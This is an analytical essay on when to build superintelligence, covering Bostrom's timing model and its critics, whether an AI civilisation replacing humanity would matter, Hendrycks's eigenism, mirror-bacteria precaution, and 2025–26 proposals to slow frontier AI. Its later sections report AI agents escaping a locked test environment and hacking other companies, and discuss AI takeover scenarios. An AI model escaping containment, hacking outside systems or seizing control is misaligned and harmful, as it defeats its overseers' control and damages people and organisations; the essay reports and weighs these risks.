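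### A pause once AGI exists

In the models so far, safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom expects safety progress to be fastest just after AGI becomes available but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers could then study the actual system and use it in their work. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that.

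If AGI already exists and the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which cuts the risk to about 10%. The pause ends when progress drops to 5% a year. The best pause is also 1.3 years if the risk starts at 50%, but 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. If AGI were five years away and developers could build it sooner, the best plan in the model would be to build it immediately and still pause for 1.3 years, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

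The advice to hurry depends on the burst of safety progress, which nobody has observed. If progress stayed at 5% a year, the same plan would lead to a launch at nearly 19% risk. The plan also requires developers to keep AGI contained while they study it. Bostrom considers that the world might become more dangerous during the pause, for example because weaker AI helps people make biological weapons. If the death rate doubled, the best pause at an 80% risk would shrink from 6.3 years to 2.6.

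He also adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk. Developers start out not knowing which of seven values, from 1% to 99%, is the actual risk, and they launch early if the system keeps passing. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If progress in the five middle years is 10% a year instead of 5%, testing shortens the average pause by two years and slightly raises that risk.

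Safety research needs computing power as well as time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a regulator who wants to limit the monthly risk of losing control of AI. The regulator also wants to keep a leading company from falling more than 12 months behind its original schedule, because a rival could then overtake it. The company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then returns to its original development path. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to keep up its original pace, and it can put much of the rest into safety.

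Gan's scenario uses estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which put the chance of catastrophe at 75% if development proceeds at full speed. Under the slower plan, the chance falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. A delay of at most a year would then raise the chance of success from 25% to 92%, far more than the 2.5% increase that Bostrom's rule requires. On these figures, even someone who cares only about people alive now should wait. But if safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan could meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

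Bostrom doesn't recommend a particular policy. Actual proposals to slow AI have to deal with companies and governments that may not cooperate. He warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into military programmes or less careful countries, or become permanent.

### The critics and Bostrom's replies

Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. A reader concluded that if a 97% risk of killing everyone is worth taking, so is a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years of life each. Most people would find this plan monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about future generations should prefer it to the gamble, because it leaves 240 million people who could continue the human race. Parfit similarly argued that killing everyone would be much worse than killing almost everyone.

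Bostrom replied that 97% is only the point where launching stops raising life expectancy, not a level of risk he considers acceptable. The simple model leaves out caution and the distribution of benefits. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that the lottery would leave survivors far better off than victims, whereas everyone would share the same fate in the gamble on superintelligence. The reader answered that the equivalence also holds in the more elaborate models, where launching is often acceptable at risks of around 20%, the same as killing one person in five. The distinction between killing people and letting technology advance doesn't clearly help Bostrom either. Those who choose to wait don't kill the people who die of old age during the delay, but if a launch failed, people would be killed by something others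 had built.

The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient decides whether to have an operation, but a few companies or governments could decide for everyone whether to launch superintelligence. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. When a reader raised a similar objection, Bostrom answered that working out the consequences can inform the choice, whoever makes it. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether a company may launch without asking people first.

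#### What people want for their children

Many people want their children and grandchildren to live well, and want humanity to continue, even if this shortens their own lives. Bostrom's paper considers altruism only toward people who are already alive. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchild's sake, while the grandchild might want an earlier one for her grandmother's sake, so he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

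The safety gained by waiting and the lives lost can't cancel out for people who haven't been born, because they have no living grandparents to save. A launch in ten years would endanger more than a billion people born in the meantime, and the model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't count them. In the online discussion of the paper, one critic argued that if earlier generations had reasoned the same way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago.

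Bostrom agreed that people have wishes about humanity's future, but said these belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in later centuries. This is weak evidence that governments care little about humanity's survival. A government that regards the end of humanity as a disaster may still do little for the people of 2500 because it doesn't know how to help them.

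#### Other ways to live longer

The 97% figure assumes that, without superintelligence, nobody now alive will live much longer than people do today. Critics objected that ordinary medicine or much less powerful AI might slow ageing, and that people could have their brains preserved in the hope that later doctors would revive them. If people alive today have a 10% chance of getting their 1,400 years by some other route, their expected remaining life without superintelligence rises from 40 years to 176, and the limit falls from 97% to 87%. At a 25% chance, the limit falls to 73%.

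Bostrom accepts that such progress would justify a longer wait. He calculates that if the effects of ageing on the death rate fell by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait for superintelligence would lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year wait would today. But he notes that research on ageing has been slow and that hardly anyone has signed up for brain preservation. He also models a fall in the death rate to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI exists. At a 50% risk, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to almost 15 years with a lower discount rate. However, he never says how likely such a fall is, so he in effect calculates his main results as if it won't happen.

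#### Why 1,400 years

Several readers called the model's figure of 1,400 years of life after launch arbitrary. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, even an endless life after launch would shorten the best delay in the basic model only from eight months to five, because people would still need to survive until the launch and through it. One reader was therefore mistaken in thinking that a figure of a million years would have made the model recommend an immediate launch in nearly every case.

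Assuming a shorter life after launch changes the result much more. If superintelligence gave people an average of 60 more years instead of 1,400, the best delay would be nearly 11 years. The model also assumes that everyone would receive the treatment and that the worst outcome is death. Readers pointed out that whoever controlled superintelligence might keep the benefits for themselves or hold everyone else in permanent servitude. Success would then be worth less, and failure could be worse than the model assumes, which are both reasons to wait.

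### A little weight on future people

Bostrom told critics that the person-affecting view might be one component of a more plausible mixed view, and he doesn't claim that it is correct. One could build such a view by counting at full weight every year of life that people alive today can expect, and counting the years of future people at a small fraction of that weight.

After a successful launch, the eight billion people alive today would have 11.2 trillion years of life, at 1,400 years each. Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of the number of future people is 10¹⁴. At 80 years each, they would live 8,000 trillion years. Even if a year of a future person's life counts for only 1% as much as a year of ours, that adds 80 trillion years, about seven times the total for everyone alive today. At a 20% risk, waiting a year is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about a quarter of a percentage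 point, rather than the two points needed when only people alive today count.

The table applies this mixture to Bostrom's basic model, with his death rate of 1 in 40. In the last column, the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year.

| Weight of a future year | Launching now beats never launching if the risk is below | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 8 months |
| 0.1% | 57% | 5.5 years |
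| 1% | 12% | 24 years |
| 10% | 1.3% | 51 years |
| 100% | 0.14% | 80 years |

These figures don't account for the possibility that AI that replaced humanity could have lives that matter. They are also based on the assumption that a long future is guaranteed without superintelligence. Ord's estimates imply an existential risk of about 7% a century from threats other than AI. If superintelligence would end those threats, waiting endangers future people too, and the two longest delays in the table fall to about 30 years. Someone who gave future years a 1% weight and thought humanity had only an even chance of a long future without superintelligence should prefer launching now to never launching, as long as the risk from launching is below 56%.

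The number of future people matters as much as the weight we give them. If existential risk stayed at one in six per century whatever we did, as in Thorstad's pessimistic case, only about 50 billion people would follow us. Even if we gave them full weight, the best delay would lengthen only to about three years, because their ordinary lifespans would total fewer years than people alive today might gain, at 1,400 years each.

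Another approach avoids estimating the number of future people. One of Bostrom's critics asked what would happen if people gave up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait before launch grows from eight months to about 11 years, and the risk at launch drops from 19% to about 6%.

These sacrifices would fall mostly on people who are already old or ill. At today's death rate, about 1.5 billion people would die during a 24-year wait, many of whom might otherwise have lived for centuries. A launch after eight months, with a 19% risk of killing everyone, would also kill about 1.5 billion people in expectation. Unlike the wait, the launch would probably kill nobody, but it could also leave no later generations.

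## If AI replaced humanity: whether the future would still be lost

If an AGI killed everyone, there would be no more human generations, but machines might go on running factories, doing mathematics and settling other planets. A large enough asteroid would leave nothing that could think or enjoy anything. Estimates of how bad extinction would be often treat both outcomes as the loss of every life that would have followed. This is plainly right for the asteroid, but for AI it depends on whether the machines' own lives would have any value.

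### The asteroid analogy

Matthew Barnett, a former researcher at the research group Epoch AI, argued in an online essay that the usual longtermist case for delaying AI borrows its force from the asteroid. That case has two steps. Lowering existential risk even slightly matters far more than reaching an advanced civilisation sooner (the astronomical waste argument). Delaying AI gives researchers time to make it safer, so it lowers existential risk. Barnett objects that the first step assumes a catastrophe that leaves nothing behind, whereas an AI takeover would leave a civilisation under new control. One can set out his argument like this:

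1. The value of a future is the total well-being of all the sentient beings in it, whatever their species.
2. An AI takeover would leave a very large civilisation of AIs.
3. We have no good reason to expect less well-being in that civilisation than in a human one.
4. So, by the standard in 1, we have no good reason to think a takeover would make the long-term future worse.
5. The usual case for delay requires that it would.
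6. So the standard in 1 does not support the usual case for delay.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends mainly on premise 3, which Barnett doesn't claim to have proved. He says that people who want to delay AI rarely offer evidence against it, and infers that their real motive is a preference for the human species. He also compares an AI takeover to the turnover of generations. Everyone alive today will die and leave the world to others, and he doesn't find it obvious that machines would be much worse heirs than people.

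Barnett agrees that extinction would be a disaster for the people it killed, but like Bostrom, he weighs it against what those people would lose if AI were delayed. In an exchange with a critic, he supposed that a ten-year pause would cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%, but that 8.3% of the world's population would die during the pause when AI-enabled medicine could have saved them. The critic expected the risk to fall by more than one percentage point for each year of the pause, which would outweigh those deaths.

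### Machines that feel nothing

An AI could run an economy without being conscious, just as a chess program can win without enjoying the game. If value depends on experience, a civilisation of machines that felt nothing would be worth no more than an empty planet. Barnett replies that many longtermists cannot easily assume AIs would feel nothing, because they believe consciousness depends on what a system computes and not on what it is made of. Greaves and MacAskill, for example, say that the leading theories of mind support this belief. Barnett also expects commercial pressure to make AIs more like persons, with complex preferences of their own. He adds that the usual arguments for fearing AI depend on AIs having such preferences, so denying that they will have them weakens the case for fearing a takeover.

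A system can pursue a goal hard enough to be dangerous whether or not anything matters to it, as a heat-seeking missile does. Even if machines can be conscious, the ones that took over might not be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they would feel nothing, and that otherwise they would live as well as people would have. A takeover would then destroy half of the future's expected value. On the impersonal view, setting aside the deaths of people alive now, that is as bad as a 50% chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity.

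### Machines with worthless aims

Conscious machines might also have bad lives. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence devotes everything to making paperclips. It would need workers but would care about their welfare only when it affected output. Barnett replies that companies train AIs on human writing, so their goals won't be random. He adds that AIs might be more inclined than people to promote well-being, and that nobody has produced much evidence either way.

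Humanity's own record of treating other sentient beings is not reassuring, since people kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. However, an AI that took over by force would not be typical. It would have killed or subdued eight billion sentient beings to get its way, which is strong evidence that it did not care about well-being in general. Someone who wants a universe full of happy machines therefore has good reason to want developers to solve alignment first.

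### Why ignorance does not make the futures equal

Barnett answers both worries by saying that an AI civilisation could be far better or far worse than ours, and that with so little information we should suspend judgement. But suspending judgement doesn't make the two futures equal in expected value, and on the impersonal view delay matters unless they are almost exactly equal.

If humanity's future would last a billion years, delaying AGI by one year would lose about a billionth of it. If the delay lowers the chance of an AI takeover by one percentage point, it is worthwhile as long as the AI civilisation would be worth more than a ten-millionth less than ours. Nothing we know suggests that the two would be that close in value.

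The arithmetic alone doesn't support caution, because it would favour hurrying if the machines' civilisation were likely to be slightly better. The reason for caution is that people couldn't undo a takeover. If humanity stays in charge, it can find out whether machines are conscious and create happy ones later, but nobody will be left to notice the mistake if machines that feel nothing take over. Staying in charge has this advantage only if people are willing to act on what they learn, so a society that had decided never to share power with machines would lose it.

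### Caring about our own kind

Some critics readily admitted the preference Barnett had accused them of. One said that human civilisation mattered more to them than an AI civilisation that had killed everyone. Another argument was that our children inherit our genes and culture and so will share most of our values, while AIs may share very few. People also have duties that come from the past, including duties to the next generation, whose influence over the future we have no right to give away.

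Barnett thinks this puts an abstract category above the individuals in it, much as a nationalist might care more about the nation than about its citizens. He suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in such arguments to see how arbitrary they sound. He also asks readers to choose between two worlds. In the first, everyone alive gets 100 years in utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens take over the Earth. In the second, everyone alive lives through two hellish years and dies painfully, and different humans replace them. He expects most people to choose the first.

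They probably would, but mainly because of what happens to people alive today. A fairer test would give everyone the same 100 good years and vary only who came next, and many people would then surely choose humans. Barnett could accept that result. He argues, correctly, that an impartial utilitarian can't appeal to this preference, but he doesn't call it irrational. The preference needn't be for biological humans as such, though. Someone who wants their language, music or research to continue, as in Scheffler's account, might be content if machines took them up and dismayed if humans forgot them.

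### A crowded future of lower value

Greaves and MacAskill base their argument about AI on persistent states rather than the asteroid analogy. These are conditions that are likely to last extremely long once the world is in them, so an action now can have lasting effects if it changes which one the world ends up in. Extinction is one such state, and rule by a superintelligence is another. They discuss AI takeover separately from extinction because they expect the world after a takeover to be populated. Whether the ruling AI's goal was to build temples, do research or make paperclips, settling the stars would help it achieve that goal, and it would need a vast workforce. Nearly all the workers might be AIs, and how well their lives went would matter morally. The value of such a world would depend largely on the ruler's goals.

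So they accept Barnett's second premise, and their concern can't be only for *Homo sapiens*. They use "human" for any descendants with comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. Allowing for digital life raises their estimate of future lives from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁸ if humanity stays on Earth, and from 10³⁶ to 10⁴⁵ if it settles the Milky Way. Nearly everyone in the largest of these futures would be a machine, even though humanity was never overthrown. Torres (2026), a hostile critic, makes a related point in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, arguing that many people in Silicon Valley who reject AI as humanity's heir still want our species to give way to "posthumans", provided these are transformed versions of themselves.

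If a takeover leaves a populated world, the loss is the difference in value between that world and the one it replaced. The table shows how this changes the estimated benefit of AI safety spending. It assumes a 1% chance of takeover this century, the bottom of the 1–10% range that Greaves and MacAskill take from surveys. It also keeps their assumption that $1 billion prevents 1% of catastrophes, and it values a human future at 10¹⁴ lives.

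| Value of the machines' civilisation, compared with ours | Future lives saved per $100, or the equivalent |
|---|---|
| As bad as ours would be good | 2,000 |
| Worth nothing | 1,000 |
| Half as good | 500 |
| 90% as good | 100 |
| 99.99% as good | 0.1 |
| Equally good | 0 |
| 10% better | −100 |

Greaves and MacAskill's figure is also 100 lives, but they start from a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction. A 1% chance of losing a tenth of the future's value gives the same result, so their estimate could hold even if the machines that replaced humanity had decent lives. Higher risk estimates, such as Ord's 1 in 10 for AI, can't go into the same calculation until someone decides how much of the future's value each kind of takeover would destroy.

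The table also leaves out the deaths of people alive today, which would be a loss however happy the machines were.

### Hendrycks's charge against utilitarians

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, agrees with Barnett that impartial utilitarians have little reason to insist on human successors, but he takes this as a reason to keep utilitarians from steering AI. His essay *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026) is about total utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximise the sum of well-being. If AIs could turn electricity into pleasure much more efficiently than people can, the theory would require us to give them every resource, even if humans had to go without.

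Hendrycks cites a paper in which Shulman and Bostrom describe a compromise that gives such AIs 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. He calls the human share a terrarium. That is a little unfair, because 0.01% of the 250 million habitable planets that Greaves and MacAskill count in the Milky Way would be 25,000. His more serious worry is what utilitarians would do if they couldn't secure both human survival and a vast amount of well-being. If the public voted to limit AI's power and keep humans in charge, utilitarians who thought AIs would govern better might release systems capable of taking over, even at some risk of extinction.

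Hendrycks's evidence that people at AI companies think this way is thin. He cites one researcher, Andrew Critch at Berkeley, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and that another 5% accept it because AI would be fitter to survive. Hendrycks also lists senior staff at AI companies, mainly Anthropic, who have links to effective altruism, but some of the links are marriages and a shared house, and he concedes that perhaps none of these people would endorse extinction. The clearest endorsement he quotes comes from the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who said it "would be OK" if humans really were holding the universe back. Hendrycks counts Sutton among the accelerationists, who want more intelligence in the universe rather than more well-being.

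Once AI can do most AI research, he thinks it may make sense for the US government to block utilitarians' influence inside the companies. Excluding people because of a moral theory would be an extreme step for a government, and it would require far better evidence about what those people would do.

Effective altruists who discussed the essay online replied that their movement is almost obsessively worried about human extinction. They added that a misaligned AI wouldn't maximise anyone's well-being, and that a theory isn't false because its conclusions are unwelcome. Impartiality would have required slave owners to free their slaves, which they would also have found unwelcome.

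The companies came closest to an answer in November, when they argued over a milder idea. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that they disagreed about whether people should willingly step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, traces that phrase to a 2023 Anthropic slide.

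People could hand decisions to an AI without accepting extinction. Zhou also describes the writer Scott Alexander's view that we should let a superintelligence of godlike wisdom and benevolence arrange the universe as it sees fit. An AI that benevolent would presumably keep us alive. The danger is that people might hand control to one that only seemed benevolent.

### Eigenism: concern that weakens with distance

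Hendrycks's alternative to utilitarianism is a theory he calls eigenism, from the German *eigen*, meaning "own". Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, treats a person's identity as a pattern of memories, values and relationships that other people partly carry. An outcome is better for you the higher this sum is:

connectedness to you × well-being, added up over everyone

Egoists in effect set connectedness at 1 for themselves and 0 for everyone else, and utilitarians set it at the same level for all. Hendrycks measures it by the share of your pattern that each being carries, and divides the value of any part that several beings carry among them. So a memory that only you and your spouse have adds a lot to your connection to each other, while a language that a billion people speak adds almost nothing to your connection to any one of them. The table shows some of his estimates for a typical person,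 which he calls illustrative.

| | Weight of each | Number | Weight together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yourself | 0.577 | 1 | 0.577 |
| Only child | 0.085 | 1 | 0.085 |
| Close AI companion, if sentient | 0.070 | 1 | 0.070 |
| Best friend | 0.020 | 1 | 0.020 |
| Family dog | 0.0038 | 1 | 0.0038 |
| Strangers from your culture | 7.5 × 10⁻¹² | 300 million | 0.0022 |
| Foreign strangers | 6.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 7.8 billion | 0.0049 |

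Connectedness also fades over time, because information degrades as people pass it on. Hendrycks concludes that we have a profound duty to our children and grandchildren, but needn't sacrifice the present for people a million years from now, who would have no connection to what we are. He gives no rate of decline. If the weight halved with each generation and the population stayed constant, all later generations together would count for no more than the present one, however long humanity lasted. With generations of 30 years, that has the same effect as discounting welfare by 2.3% a year, though Hendrycks gives later people less weight because they are less connected to us, not because they live later.

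He also responds to the non-identity problem by arguing that future people continue our pattern whoever they are, so a policy that leaves them badly off harms something we care about even if it harms no particular person.

Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger, attacked the theory in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*. He wrote it before the September essay, which names him as someone who would hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs". Adelstein argues that similarity has no moral importance in itself, since a stranger who shares your favourite colour has no greater claim on you, and that we should help our children for their sake, not because they are partly us. Hendrycks's estimates are also hard to defend, since they imply that you matter over 100 times as much as everyone in other countries put together, and that the family dog matters more than three-quarters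 as much as all those people. Adelstein's objection about copies is especially relevant to machines. On this theory, identical copies share a fixed amount of concern, so making a million copies of a suffering AI adds almost nothing to the badness.

Hendrycks says that eigenism rules out replacing humanity with AIs. He proves that adding any number of barely happy AIs to a flourishing society makes things worse by that society's standards, because the AIs take a share of the credit for common knowledge from people who are better off. But the September essay is about blissful AIs, and under the same formula, adding AIs that are better off than we are counts as a gain. Suppose that AIs killed everyone and carried on only our common knowledge, which made up 1% of our society's pattern. Under the formula, the replacement would be an improvement if the AIs' average well-being was more than 100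 times ours. Hendrycks offers an optional version in which extra well-being counts for less the better off someone is, which would raise that threshold.

### Which duties protect humans in particular

The rights of people alive today give the strongest protection against replacement by AI. They forbid killing eight billion people, no matter how happy the machines that replaced them would be. The person-affecting view also counts those deaths in full. But neither these rights nor the person-affecting view requires that humans exist in the future. If a generation was content to have no children and left the world to machines, it would violate no one's rights. A conscious AI might also have rights, such as a right not to be deleted or made to suffer.

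On the impersonal view, the existence of good lives is what matters, whatever kind of beings live them. This gives us a reason to protect future humans from being replaced by machines only if the humans would have better lives than the machines or would outnumber them.

Other grounds for preserving humanity fall in between. Frick values humanity for its language, reason, morality, music and science, and machines might have all of these. An inheritance needs heirs, but they may not have to be human. Eigenism favours whoever is closest to us, which today mostly means other humans, though it might rank a sentient AI companion above a best friend. Of the accounts in this debate, only Jonas's imperative to preserve "genuine human life" explicitly mentions humans, and he could not say what it was based on.

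A parliament therefore doesn't need to know whether machines can be conscious if it restricts AI to protect its living citizens. But if it restricts AI for the sake of 10¹⁴ future lives, it needs to know, or at least to explain why it should wait until somebody does.

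## Slowing frontier AI in 2025 and 2026, and the call to stop work on mirror bacteria

A parliament that restricts AI to protect its living citizens still has to act before anyone can prove the danger is real. Biologists recently faced the same problem with mirror bacteria, but it was much easier for them to deal with because they had little to give up.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right gloves. All known organisms build their proteins mainly from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Nobody has made one, and it would probably take at least a decade of expensive work.

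In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in the journal *Science* against making mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect or destroy a mirror bacterium. If it could survive outside the laboratory, it might infect people, animals and plants, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. The scientists weren't certain of this, but after a long technical review they could not find a good reason to rule it out. Some of them had hoped to make mirror cells themselves.

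A group of scientists asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe, and asked funders not to pay for attempts. Scientists, funders and officials met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss how to put this into practice, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. None of these steps legally binds laboratories. Researchers also disagree about how much preparatory work to stop, because some of it could help medicine.

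Stopping short of creating a mirror bacterium gives up little. Mirror-image molecules are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can already make many of them without a living cell. A mirror bacterium might have made larger molecules more cheaply, in cultures that ordinary viruses would not have spoiled, but no patient was waiting for a treatment that only a mirror bacterium could provide.

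Since the benefits were modest, the scientists didn't need a good estimate of the risk. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance that the bacteria would kill everyone amounts to 800,000 expected deaths among people alive today. That is far too many to accept for cheaper manufacturing, even without counting later generations.

### Three versions of the precautionary principle

The scientists were applying a form of the precautionary principle, the idea that we should sometimes act against a possible harm before we have proof of it. Its best-known statement is in the Rio Declaration, adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference. Under the declaration, "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This weak version of the principle, which the International Court of Justice relied on in its climate opinion, rules out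 one excuse for doing nothing but doesn't require any particular measure. Because the measures must be cost-effective, someone still has to compare their costs and benefits.

The strong version goes further by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. Scientists, lawyers and activists who met in 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, took this position. They also said that people should take precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. Under the strong version, an AI company would have to show that its next model was safe, whereas the weak version would only let a government restrict the model without first showing that it was dangerous.

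The third version applies only to catastrophes. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner based it on Rawls's conditions for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In Gardiner's version, we should choose this way when we lack reliable probabilities, we care relatively little about the gains we would give up, and the other options could lead to outcomes we could hardly accept. He adds that the feared outcomes must be realistic.

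The legal scholar Cass Sunstein pressed the standard objection to the strong version of the precautionary principle, which is that it forbids every option. A regulator who holds back a new drug because it might be harmful exposes patients to the disease that the drug might have cured, so a principle that forbids risking harm forbids both approving the drug and refusing it. People who think the principle gives clear advice have usually noticed only one of these two risks.

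Defenders of the precautionary principle have three replies. The first is proportionality, which requires the burden of a precaution to match how grave and how plausible the harm is. If two measures work equally well, we should choose the less burdensome one. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds a consistency test, which requires us to apply the standard of evidence we use to justify a precaution to the harms the precaution might cause. If a ban could lead to a catastrophe by a route just as plausible as the one it blocks, the principle doesn't support the ban.

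Defenders of precaution also set a threshold of plausibility, because anyone can invent a story in which a harmless act destroys the world. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened near Geneva, some people feared it would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had been producing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth, which put the fear below the threshold. The risk from mirror bacteria meets the threshold because specialists in several fields examined how the harm could happen and found no comparable reassurance.

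A halt to work on mirror bacteria also passes the other tests, since it would sacrifice little and could not plausibly cause a disaster. It fits all of Gardiner's conditions. AI fits two of them reasonably well, since the probabilities are unreliable and the worst outcomes are unacceptable. But the conditions also require that people care relatively little about the gains they might give up, and few people who expect AI to cure cancer would say that about a cure.

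### What the AI proposals ask, and for whose sake

The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". In the organisers' own poll, 64% of Americans agreed with this approach and 5% supported the status quo. The statement's reasons include lost freedom and dignity, people becoming economically obsolete, threats to national security and possible human extinction. It doesn't mention future generations, although they would suffer from some of these harms.

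By the next summer the companies had more reason to worry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes what they disclosed between April and July. An unreleased Anthropic model had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws unnoticed for nearly two decades. Another Anthropic model was writing more than 80% of the company's code. In July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies.

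A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including some senior executives, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (figure from Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The letter, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that society may need "the option to buy time" for security measures and stronger oversight, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. Its stated purpose is to realise AI's potential, which suggests benefits for people alive now or soon. Neither the request nor the argument for buying time refers to later generations.

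In September, Anthropic's chief executive asked for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and because OpenAI's escaped agents had shown what a misaligned group of AIs could do. He feared that within 6–12 months such a group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harms and benefits he describes are mostly near-term. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

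Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into a plan for legislation in November, with five parts:

- Companies must assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations must test the models.
- Independent evaluators must work inside each company, with roughly the access that employees have.
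- A much more capable model may not help to improve later models until a waiting period has passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.
- The government can block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. He says the risks can become "very small" with the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

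The AI Futures Project, whose estimates Gan used to model a regulator, doubts it too. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes for the group that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. The group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If China seemed determined to race whatever happened, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The group's main goal is to prevent "existentially dangerous AIs" until developers know with high confidence how to make them safe. That would protect future generations, but the group doesn't base the goal on their interests.

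So a person who gave no weight to anyone born after today could support all of these proposals, and rejecting longtermism isn't by itself an objection to them. Their proponents may still care about the far future but appeal to living voters because that is more likely to succeed, which is the approach Shulman and Thornley recommended to longtermists.

### Whether one side should stop first

Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) thinks the incentives may be less bleak. Carlsmith, the philosopher who broke the argument for AI risk into six steps, now works at Anthropic but is giving his own views. He imagines two rival countries. The chance of extinction is 50% if yours builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does,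 and 10% if both hold back.

If its rival is racing, a government has reason to race too, since this lowers the chance of extinction from 60% to 50% and gives it more influence over what follows. If the rival holds back, racing would raise the chance from 10% to 50%, and winning is probably not worth the added risk. Each government therefore does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. An agreement is easier to sustain here than in a prisoner's dilemma, but each government must believe that the other will keep to it. A government that didn't believe in the danger would race whatever its rival did.

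A company faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, argues against the view that careful companies must stop even if their rivals don't. He prefers a global pause, ideally lasting decades. But if that fails, he wants careful companies to be ahead so they can use their lead for safety research with the most advanced AI available. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company could stop conditionally. It would move its staff to safety work and products, invite others to join, and resume training if they didn't.

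The underlying ethical question is whether a company should care only about the total risk to humanity or also about its own part in it. If only the total matters, stopping alone is pointless when a less careful rival takes the lead. Someone who thinks the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to prevent harm could still refuse to build a system that might kill everyone, even knowing that somebody else will build it. Irving's conditional pause fits a concern with total risk better than it fits a stricter duty not to harm, because it lets the company resume imposing the risk.

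### How much delay is worth

The computer scientist Emma Pierson wrote in *The Atlantic* in June 2026 that slowing AI down would delay cures, but she thought the delay was worth accepting for safer AI. One person can't accept that delay on behalf of every patient, but assuming that patients would refuse it is no safer. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want their families put in danger for the chance of a cure.

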